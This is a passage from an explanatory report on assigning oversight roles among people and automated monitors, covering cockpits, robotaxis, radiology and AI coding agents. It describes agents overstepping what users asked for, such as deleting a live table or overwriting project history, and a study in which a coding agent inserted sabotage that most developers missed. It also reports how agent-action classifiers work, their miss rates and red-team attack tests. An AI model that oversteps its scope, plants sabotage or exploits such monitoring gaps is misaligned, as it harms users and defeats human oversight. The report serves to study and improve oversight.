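Being alone also made it harder to keep watch. In another simulator experiment described in the final report, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A second pilot would normally notice this. In an older study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as quickly, and a flight attendant who looked in every fifteen minutes would usually notice much later.

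Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise, although few crews took part and the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. Pilots also found much of the hydraulic failure manageable because the A350's autopilot kept working and its checklists were clear. Several thought the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

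EASA concluded that the research had not sufficiently shown that single-pilot operations are as safe as current cockpits. The main gaps were in cross-checking, recovery from sleep and detecting incapacitation. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further.

Nine crews are far too few to measure the risk of accidents, and the manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add, so this doesn't show that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous. The important difference from Uber is that EASA asked for evidence that one pilot could do the work of two before allowing it. Uber had taken the second person out of its test cars because a tablet made one of that person's tasks easier.

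### Reviewers who didn't direct the agent

The obvious equivalent for AI agents is to have someone other than the user check the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends treating the task and its oversight as separate layers, each with its own people, goals and time. One person might check individual outputs while another looks for patterns over weeks. Under this framework, an organisation also has to assign oversight explicitly, because it doesn't arise by itself.

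A reviewer who didn't ask for the database move has no stake in finishing it today and hasn't spent the morning watching the agent get things right. But they don't know what the engineer told the agent, which compromises she accepted, or which parts of the change worried her. They may spend most of their time working out what the change is for, and approve it once it makes sense.

The lack of context isn't always a serious handicap. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers extended a stranger's code about as well whether or not AI had helped to write it. But they had to understand the code well enough to change it, whereas a reviewer can approve code without understanding it. The experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were already treating passed tests as proof that an agent's code was correct. A reviewer who does the same adds very little beyond a second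 name on the record.

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* gives a rough idea of how much a careful second reviewer could help. If a second person of similar ability independently checked the agent's code for a defect that the automatic checks miss, the chance that at least one of them would fix it would rise from 75% to 94% on the easiest task, but only from 8% to 15% on the hardest. When nearly everyone overlooks an error, each additional reviewer of the same kind improves the chance of finding it only slightly.

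A separate oversight role can also be unrewarding. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors knew the subject and were independent, since they took no part in the conversations. They had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

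The researchers redesigned the tutors' screen. Tutors found the work more interesting when they could filter which conversations to read, and they liked being able to share examples with each other. But they still doubted whether the work mattered, and Faas and colleagues concluded that a better screen couldn't fix that. The lecturer had used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors on one course can't show how common this is, but people in those conditions seem to have little reason to keep looking closely.

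The tutors also read the conversations after they had ended. This kind of review can improve later answers but can't undo those already given. To prevent an agent from wrongly deleting a database table, someone has to check the command before it runs. If the agent sends forty requests a day, that means either interrupting a colleague forty times or choosing which few requests warrant an interruption.

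For the database move, the best choice would have been whoever maintains the login page. That person might know less about databases than the engineer and nothing about what she had told the agent, but they would know that the login page still used the old table. Before the agent started, the engineer could have sent them the plan and asked whether anything they maintained depended on these tables.

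## Giving a role to a machine

The person who maintains the login page could read one plan, but could hardly check forty commands a day on top of their own work. A program can check every command without losing focus, and it has no other work to finish. Companies have therefore begun to give programs the role of monitor and, in robotaxis, the role of fallback too. In radiology, some doctors want to go further and give whole cases to the AI, so that a person and a machine no longer share each decision.

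### How an automated checker works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the user as monitor. The agent needs no review to read or search files, or to make most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the classifier works in two stages. The first immediately decides whether to allow an action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons about the same material at more length and may allow it.

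That material consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out the output of the agent's commands, because a web page or file might contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

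The omission limits what the classifier can catch. If the engineer had used auto mode for her database move, the classifier would have had her request to move the user records and the agent's command to delete the old table. It wouldn't have had the fact that the login page still used the table, unless she had mentioned it. It might still have stopped the command, because by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks the deletion of a data store that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. But if she had told the agent to delete that table after copying the records, the classifier would probably have allowed the deletion.

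After a block, the agent receives a reason and usually either finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and users can also set rules that require the agent to ask them. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action instead of running it unchecked. This partly addresses Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm system stops working, since it covers a classifier that crashes but not one that keeps returning verdicts after it has become less accurate.

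OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar but narrower checker, which reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox Codex works in. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The checker reviewed 720 of them, each of which would have interrupted somebody under manual approval, and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

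### What the checkers miss

Both companies have published miss rates, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's checker independently. The results differ enormously:

| Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026: 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
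| Ji and colleagues, April 2026: deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| OpenAI, April 2026: synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Apollo Research, reported August 2026: synthetic attacks, before and after changes to Anthropic's checker | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary work because those actions came from real sessions, but it is imprecise. It amounts to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

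Some of those misses result from reducing interruptions. On its own, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, using the first stage alone would cause about 780 extra needless blocks for each extra harmful action caught. That trade-off is poor for a throwaway prototype but may be worthwhile for a live customer database, especially since the agent deals with most blocks itself.

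Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. More than a third of the agent's actions never reached the classifier. Of the 160 that did, it blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity (d′ in the signal detection formulas) was about zero.

The researchers chose these tasks because they are hard to judge, and they say the result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result also predates the improvements that Anthropic announced in August. But people often give agents vague instructions, and the test suggests that when they do, they can infer very little from a block or the absence of one.

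The improvements came from a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work and passed the successful ones to Anthropic, which changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. On those, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

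The gain on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fix particular vulnerabilities. Anthropic points out that the 7% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Because of the 2%, a user who had learned what the old version reliably stopped would have been wrong about some of it after the update, and nothing on the screen would have shown the difference.

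A test of hidden instructions produced a more impressive result, but it is weaker evidence of what the checker adds. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But when the same models ran without the checker, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or less than one in 720. The models were already so resistant that the checker could make almost no measurable difference. The effect of a checker was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's checker switched on. OpenAI has since updated that checker.

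### What is left for the person

The engineer handled forty requests a day. If she switched to a checker that forwarded questions at the rate in OpenAI's sample, she would get one about every six days. She would have more time to read it, but she would have seen none of the work that led up to it. After a week without a question, she would also have little reason to look at what the checker had let through.

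This is what the companies are selling. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. One night he started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three code changes for him to review. The seller chose these customer stories, but they fit the move towards less step-by-step approval that Anthropic measured earlier. The checker uses the time saved to run more agents.

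According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An automated checker removes the prompts, but it also frees time for more competing work. It is still an open question whether engineers with a checker look less carefully at what it has passed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people apply Bainbridge's ironies to software agents by analogy but haven't measured them there.

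Going back to asking the person about every action would not help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that safety is highest when the guard escalates only some actions. In an invented example, a guard passes 50 actions a day to a reviewer, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, and she catches 80% of those, or 6.4. If it passed on 500, including all 10, and fatigue cut her catch rate to 40%, she would stop only 4. The best number to escalate depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how well the guard ranks the actions. If its ranking is no better than chance, as on Ji's ambiguous tasks, letting it choose which actions to show her does not help.

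The person also has to find out what the checker misses, which she can't learn from the actions it flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people regularly review a sample of unflagged actions. A purely random sample would reveal misses far too slowly. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the checker misses 17% of those, about one in 5,900 of the actions it lets through is harmful. An engineer who reviewed 20 a week would find one every five or six years. The sample therefore has to concentrate on places where the checker is likely to fail, such as vague requests and the kinds of action it never reviews.

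Some users already divide the work this way. Vorwerck reports that a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when a session touches production systems. The Nuro engineer does the same when the agent is about to send comments to colleagues in his name. Both base the choice on the possible consequences, which a person can judge before the work starts. Predicting which harmless-looking command will need attention is harder.

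Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls the far end of this development "management by exception", in which one agent directs many others and people deal only with what goes wrong. He expects its typical problems to be long review queues and alert fatigue. So the approval fatigue that the checker was supposed to end could return when one person receives the exceptions from hundreds of agents.

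### A car that stops by itself

Even with an automated monitor, somebody has to take over when the agent can't continue. Robotaxi companies have tried to remove that need too. A driverless car has to be able to reach a **minimal risk condition** by itself, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish the trip. People then help it remotely, and they don't have to react within seconds because the car has already brought itself to a stop.

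News reports often call anyone who does such work a "remote operator", but the jobs differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who is the fallback in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| In-car safety monitor | Watches the road from inside the car and can stop it | The person, together with the car |
| Remote assistance | Answers the car's questions or suggests a route, while the car keeps driving itself | The car |
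| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a data connection | The remote driver, and the car if the connection fails |

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat of each car. As at Uber, one person watched a machine that usually does well, but Tesla's monitor had no steering wheel. Tesla began to offer some rides without the monitor in January 2026. In Las Vegas, a person at a desk for the German company Vay remotely drives a rental car to the customer. One driver can handle only one moving car at a time, so this saves little labour while the car is on the road.

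Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, relies on remote assistance. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, the company said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It put the typical connection delay at a quarter of a second or less, which doesn't include the time an assistant needs to understand the scene. The assistants give advice that the car's software can follow or reject.

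China's transport ministry set a very different ratio in its 2023 guidelines, which require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. A person who may have to intervene in the driving can look after far fewer cars than one who answers an occasional question, so the two ratios don't show whose cars drive better. Waymo can have one person for every 43 cars only because a car that gets no answer can wait.

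### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm before they cross. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It also admitted that the blackout caused a spike in these requests, and that the resulting backlog left cars waiting in the road, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

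Each car's behavior was sensible on its own, but they all needed help at the same time for the same reason. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, and so can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are idle most of the time. If a blackout makes every car request help once every ten minutes, 300 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 160 a minute until the cars stop sending requests. A company that staffs for the average day will have too few assistants on the days when stopped cars do the most damage.

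The manoeuvre that leads to the stop can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than standing in a traffic lane, but here the car would have needed to detect that somebody was underneath it. A person checking the cameras remotely before it moved again might have seen her.

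Pausing a software agent can also do harm, such as when it is halfway through a database move, so somebody has to prepare a safe state before the work begins. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or leaves everything as it was. The agent could also have renamed the old table instead of deleting it. The login page would still have failed, but anyone could have restored it in seconds by changing the name back.

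Designers disagree about what an agent should do when nobody is there to answer. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now skips the blocked action and keeps working. OpenAI's checker stops the agent after repeated refusals. Continuing makes sense if the remaining work doesn't depend on the blocked step, since stopping can leave an overnight job unfinished. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if an agent keeps acting while a question is pending, a "no" may arrive after other steps have built on the action. It advises specifying in advance which later actions have to wait.

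### Giving whole cases to the AI

A checker and a robotaxi assistant both leave a person involved in some of the machine's decisions. Rajpurkar and Topol (2025), in *Beyond Assistance*, argue that separating the roles would often work better in radiology. They propose three arrangements. In the first, the AI prepares the case, for instance by gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, such as clearly normal chest X-rays, and radiologists handle the rest.

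The case for the third arrangement draws on an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, but showing them the history did.

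The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they mistakenly treated the two as independent. Suppose a shadow on the image makes a radiologist think that a disease is four times as likely as before, and the AI, reacting to the same shadow, also reports a factor of four. Multiplying the two gives 16, which would be right if the evidence were independent, but both factors come from one shadow, so the correct factor is much closer to four.

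Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that it would be best to assign most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This conclusion holds only as long as people combine the evidence badly, because a radiologist who weighed both opinions correctly could never do worse on average by also seeing the AI's. Rajpurkar was involved in both the experiment and the later proposal, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

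The largest relevant trial, MASAI in Sweden, tested a less radical change. About 106,000 women who had mammograms were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read the mammograms in the usual way. In the other, an AI system first gave each woman a risk score from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The AI group required 44% fewer readings than the usual method.

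Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It concerns interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
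| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, and it did, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading was better. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer two years early can be valuable, but longer follow-up is needed to learn how often it was.

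In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every mammogram and knew the AI's assessment of it, so every decision was shared. The trial therefore does not prove that an AI can handle whole cases alone. It varied the amount of human attention by case, and this worked very well. The result also eases a worry from research on rare targets, that radiologists reading a stream of mammograms already labelled low-risk might miss more of the cancers in it. If they did, the AI's help more than made up for it overall.

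The two studies appear to disagree about whether AI help is useful. However, the radiologists in the first had to estimate the probability of many conditions, while those in MASAI looked for one disease and made one decision. The MASAI radiologists also used the system every day in a working clinic. Either difference could explain why they benefited more from AI.

### Taking some of the work back

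If an AI handles all the ordinary cases, the people who are supposed to notice when it goes wrong will no longer see those cases. An older experiment suggests that this would make them worse at noticing its failures. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used much the same flight simulation as the earlier complacency study, with the engines under automated control over three half-hour sessions.

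For the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the automation's failures. Then, in the middle of the second session, one group had to look after the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard had to do this. A third group kept using the automation throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before, and the improvement lasted into later periods of the experiment.

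A later attempt to build on this was less successful. Jones (2007), in *Effect of Repeated Function Allocation and Reliability on Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave 27 students repeated five-minute periods of manual control and compared them with 27 who had none. The students detected more malfunctions during the manual periods, as expected when they were doing the task themselves, but the benefit apparently didn't carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short to have a lasting effect. With only nine people in each condition, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

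*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of automation that hands work back and forth in this way. Such automation improved scores on safety measures, such as detecting critical events, by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.55. At the central estimate, the average person with such a system does better than about 62% of people without one. The average is hard to interpret because some studies compared these systems with fully manual work and others with fixed automation. Systems that switched based on the person's performance showed the smallest and least consistent benefits. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

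Handing work back to a person also has drawbacks. Each handover changes the mode, and someone may not notice the change. While the person does the task, any advantage the automation had is lost. If a hospital's AI reads normal X-rays better than most of its radiologists, giving a doctor ten minutes of practice could mean slightly worse readings for some patients, unless the AI reads the same images separately and somebody compares the results.

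The implications for full separation depend on whether anyone is still expected to watch the AI's share of the cases. If a hospital lets the AI clear certain X-rays and accepts its error rate, nobody has to monitor those cases, so fading attention is not a problem. But hospitals will probably still expect their radiologists to notice if the AI deteriorates after an update, and to read everything when the system is down. The radiologists then remain its monitor and fallback, even if the workflow diagram doesn't show it, and the 1996 experiment is a reason to keep sending them some of the AI's ordinary cases. Having them read these cases without seeing the AI's verdict would also help show what the AI misses.

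The engineer's nearest equivalent to this remedy would have been to move one of the tables by hand before letting the agent move the others. That would also have been her best chance of finding out what the login page depended on. Bringing back a few permission prompts would be a poor substitute, because Parasuraman's participants improved after doing the automated task themselves, and with prompts she would only be approving the agent's commands.

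## How to assign the roles in an AI deployment

After the morning when customers couldn't log in, the engineer's company wants to keep using agents but stop relying on one person for everything. Suppose it has ten engineers, all with coding agents that can change the software its customers use. It is better to start with the possible failures than with who is free to do more oversight, because each failure limits how long anyone has to respond, which immediately rules out some people.

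The procedure has six steps:

1. List each failure that matters and its time budget.
2. Name who notices the failure, who decides what to do and who repairs the damage.
3. Check that each of them has enough information, authority and time.
4. Remove any role that no person can perform.
5. Write rules for passing a role from one holder to another.
6. Test the arrangement and revise it.

Nobody has tested these steps as a package, although research on cockpits, cars and agents supports most of them separately.

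### From failures to names

The first two steps might produce a table like this one. The time budgets are assumptions, and a real company would estimate its own from past incidents.

| Failure | Time budget (assumed) | Who notices | Who decides | Who repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command deletes live data | None once it runs | Automated checker, before the command runs | The checker blocks it; the data's owner can allow it | Database engineer, from a backup |
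| A change breaks the login page | 15 minutes | Alarm on failed logins | Engineer on call | Engineer on call |
| New code miscalculates refunds | Up to a month, until invoices go out | Reviewer from the billing team | Billing team | Engineer who requested the code |
| The agent sends a password outside the company | None once it is sent | Network filter, before anything leaves | The filter blocks it | Security engineer, who replaces the password |

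Before the incident, all twelve cells on the right would have named the engineer. That couldn't work because the tasks have such different time budgets. Only a check before the command runs can save live data, whereas a person who understands refunds has weeks to find a wrong total.

For the third step, *Keeping an Eye on AI* offers useful questions. Can the monitor get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly? Does the person who intervenes have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and is there an action that would work without unacceptable downsides? The engineer on call lacks the relevant information, because an alarm about failed logins doesn't show what the agent changed. The company can fix this by attaching a list of the agent's latest changes to the alarm. The billing reviewer may lack permission to act, if only the engineering manager can hold back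 a release.

Authority also depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation governs every agent. This company's system fits that definition, so the company can fill in the whole table itself. If its agent began negotiating with a supplier's agent, the company could stop only its own agent and would have to agree on some of the names with the supplier.

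The fourth step is to end that morning's arrangement, in which the engineer approved every command while doing other work. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Faas and colleagues cite a taxonomy that treats a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and they argue that such a gate provides no oversight when approval becomes routine.

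If a company removes the role, it still has to deal with the risk. It can give the role to a machine, like the checker in the table. It can also make the failure impossible by giving agents credentials that can't delete production tables. Or it can lengthen the time budget, for instance by having agents rename old tables and a scheduled job delete them two weeks later. People would then have two weeks to find a mistake that nobody could otherwise undo. If none of these is possible, agents shouldn't do that task.

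Developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. In the same survey, autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. How closely an agent is supervised therefore seems to depend more on the developer than on what the agent could damage.

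### Comparing three arrangements

Some failures leave a real choice about who should hold the roles. A simple model helps to compare the options:

P(harm prevented) = P(notice) × P(act in time) × P(act correctly)

Each later factor covers only the cases in which the earlier ones succeeded. A person who notices every failure, acts in time for half of them and chooses the right repair in half of those cases prevents a quarter of the harm.

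Consider the broken login page. In one arrangement, the engineer directs the agent, watches it and repairs whatever it breaks. In another, a colleague watches the agent's changes and the login page's maintainer stands by. In the last, an alarm monitors logins and calls an engineer who may be in a meeting or asleep. Every number below is an assumption, with the range in which the true value might lie:

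| Arrangement | Notice | Act in time | Act correctly | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in all roles | 30% (10–50) | 80% (60–95) | 70% (50–90) | 17% |
| Separate people | 60% (30–70) | 70% (50–90) | 85% (70–95) | 36% |
| Automated monitor, engineer on call | 95% (90–99) | 70% (40–90) | 70% (55–85) | 47% |

The automated monitor comes out best. If we vary each of the nine numbers across its range, one at a time, only the chance that the engineer on call acts in time changes which arrangement comes first. If that chance falls below about 54%, separate people do better.

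When factors are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by a tenth cuts the result by a tenth, so the factor that matters most is the one the company knows least about. The company can test an alarm hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it may not know how long its engineers take to restore a login page at 3 a.m.

Those response times probably include a long tail of slow responses, as they do in driving. If the median is 10 minutes and the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 70% of responses fall within the 15-minute budget, as the table assumes. A median of 14 minutes would be enough to make separate people the better choice. Improving the alarm from 95% to 99% would prevent only about 2% more of the harm, whereas doubling the time budget to 30 minutes would raise the total prevented from 47% to 61%.

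The company could also have the alarm undo the latest change automatically. The response would then nearly always come in time, but it would more often be wrong, since restoring the old software doesn't bring back a deleted table. If the response were right 60% of the time, this arrangement would prevent about 56% of the harm.

The ranking doesn't hold for other failures. When there is a month to find a refund error, nearly everyone acts in time, but an alarm rarely detects a wrong total. If it detected 20% of such errors, the automated arrangement would prevent 14% of the harm, while giving the roles to separate people would prevent 51%. A company therefore needs to assign the roles individually for each kind of failure.

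The alarm's 95% figure also holds only if the engineer believes the alarm. That is reasonable to assume for a login page, which anyone can check in seconds, but much less so for a warning about suspicious code. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. Where a false alarm does little harm, a machine that blocks the change is safer than one that only warns about it.

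The model leaves out false alarms and cost. An alarm that goes off every night scores well on noticing, but it stops helping once the engineer silences her phone. A full-time monitor would occupy a tenth of this company's engineers, which is hard to justify for a login page but might be reasonable for a hospital's drug records.

### How many agents one person can oversee

The setups described so far have one agent per person, but engineers often run several at once. Robotics researchers faced the question of how many robots one person can handle earlier, and called that number the **fan-out**.

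Suppose an agent works alone for a while (the neglect time, NT) and then needs some of the engineer's attention (the interaction time, IT). While it works alone, she can attend to NT/IT other agents, one after another, and return just as it needs her. Counting the original agent as well gives

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The same result follows from her attention, because each agent takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of her time and the shares can't add up to more than one. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use this attention demand to judge a robot's interface.

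If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the engineer's attention, the fan-out is 5. But running five agents would keep her busy every minute of the day, and each agent would have to need her just as she finished with the last one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite several studies in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying under that limit would alone reduce the number of agents from five to three or four.

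Real agents also need help at the same time, so some have to wait. Others wait because nobody has noticed that they need anything. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The engineer also has to remember what each agent was doing before she can help it. With assumed times in minutes, the estimate shrinks quickly:

| What the estimate includes | Neglect | Interaction | Waiting | Fan-out |
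|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the help itself | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Plus 2 minutes to reorient | 12 | 5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Plus 3 minutes in a queue or unnoticed | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

In simulations of people supervising unmanned aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the time aircraft spent waiting for attention lowered the number one operator was predicted to handle by up to 67%. Aircraft waited mainly because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't realise they were needed. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system that involved people only in exceptions, and Cummings and Mitchell present even these reduced capacities as upper limits. Companies that expect an automated checker to let each engineer run dozens of agents may therefore be overestimating how many one person can supervise.

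Measuring interaction time with a single agent makes the estimate of how many agents one person can run too high. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people working with a web agent spent only about 14 to 24 seconds intervening. With 24 seconds of interaction and 12 minutes of neglect, the simple formula gives 31 agents per person. But someone working with one agent doesn't have to choose between agents or recall what the others were doing. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, include both in interaction time and expect it to grow as people take on more robots.

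Neglect time is even easier to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. In practice, people left robots alone for much less time. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short goals when they didn't trust it.

Coding agents make this worse, because a robot stuck behind a tree has visibly stopped, while an agent that has deleted the wrong table keeps working and its status light stays green. The agent may work for 12 minutes before it next asks a question, but the time it can safely be ignored could be much shorter.

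Reading everything an agent writes isn't a solution either. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while the average adult reads about 5. One minute of output would take six to nine minutes to read. If the agent waited for its reader, the fan-out would be about 1.1, and the agent would be idle most of the time.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. The most common number of sessions was three, reported by eight people. Their maximums were usually between three and eight, although one person described handing out small, isolated tasks across 20 cloud sessions. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had never seen, and one "couldn't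 even remember what I had told Copilot".

The researchers then built a dashboard, ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers tried similar short tasks with and without it. On average, they completed tickets (small units of work) 63% faster with the dashboard and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

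With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and ticket counts don't measure how many defects got through. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a dashboard can show that an agent has finished without showing whether its work is right. It reduces waiting time, so one person can direct more agents, but it may do little to help that person catch their mistakes.

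Experienced people choose to run three sessions, but that isn't necessarily the number they can oversee safely. Three would be a reasonable starting limit for the company on work that engineers can easily undo. When an agent is changing the live database, its engineer should probably run no others.

### Rules for passing a role on

The company also has to settle how the login page becomes somebody else's problem. Its rules might be:

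- When more than 5% of logins fail for two minutes, the alarm pauses every agent that is changing production software and calls the engineer on call. Nobody has to decide whether the problem is serious enough.
- The engineer who started the agent remains the fallback until the engineer on call answers "I have it".
- The handover covers what the agent was supposed to do, what it has changed, what is still running and how to undo it. The engineer on call then repeats what they will do first.
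- The agent restarts only when the engineer on call hands it back to a named person.

The rules also need to limit how long the alarm waits for an answer before calling a second engineer. A five-minute wait would use up a third of the time budget, and the second engineer, whose median response was also 10 minutes, would then be late half the time. Calling the second engineer after two minutes would raise the chance of a response in time to about 63%.

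Software should enforce these rules as far as possible. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* said that an agent can fail to follow written guidance as its context fills up, whereas a hook, a piece of code, "fires every time". When logins fail, it is safer for the company to cut off its agent's access automatically than to rely on an instruction to pause.

### Measuring whether anyone is doing the job

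The most direct way to test whether the person named as monitor is performing the role is a **seeded error**, a known mistake that the company plants in the work to see whether the monitor notices. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener then learns it was a test, and supervisors can see what share of the fake weapons each screener caught.

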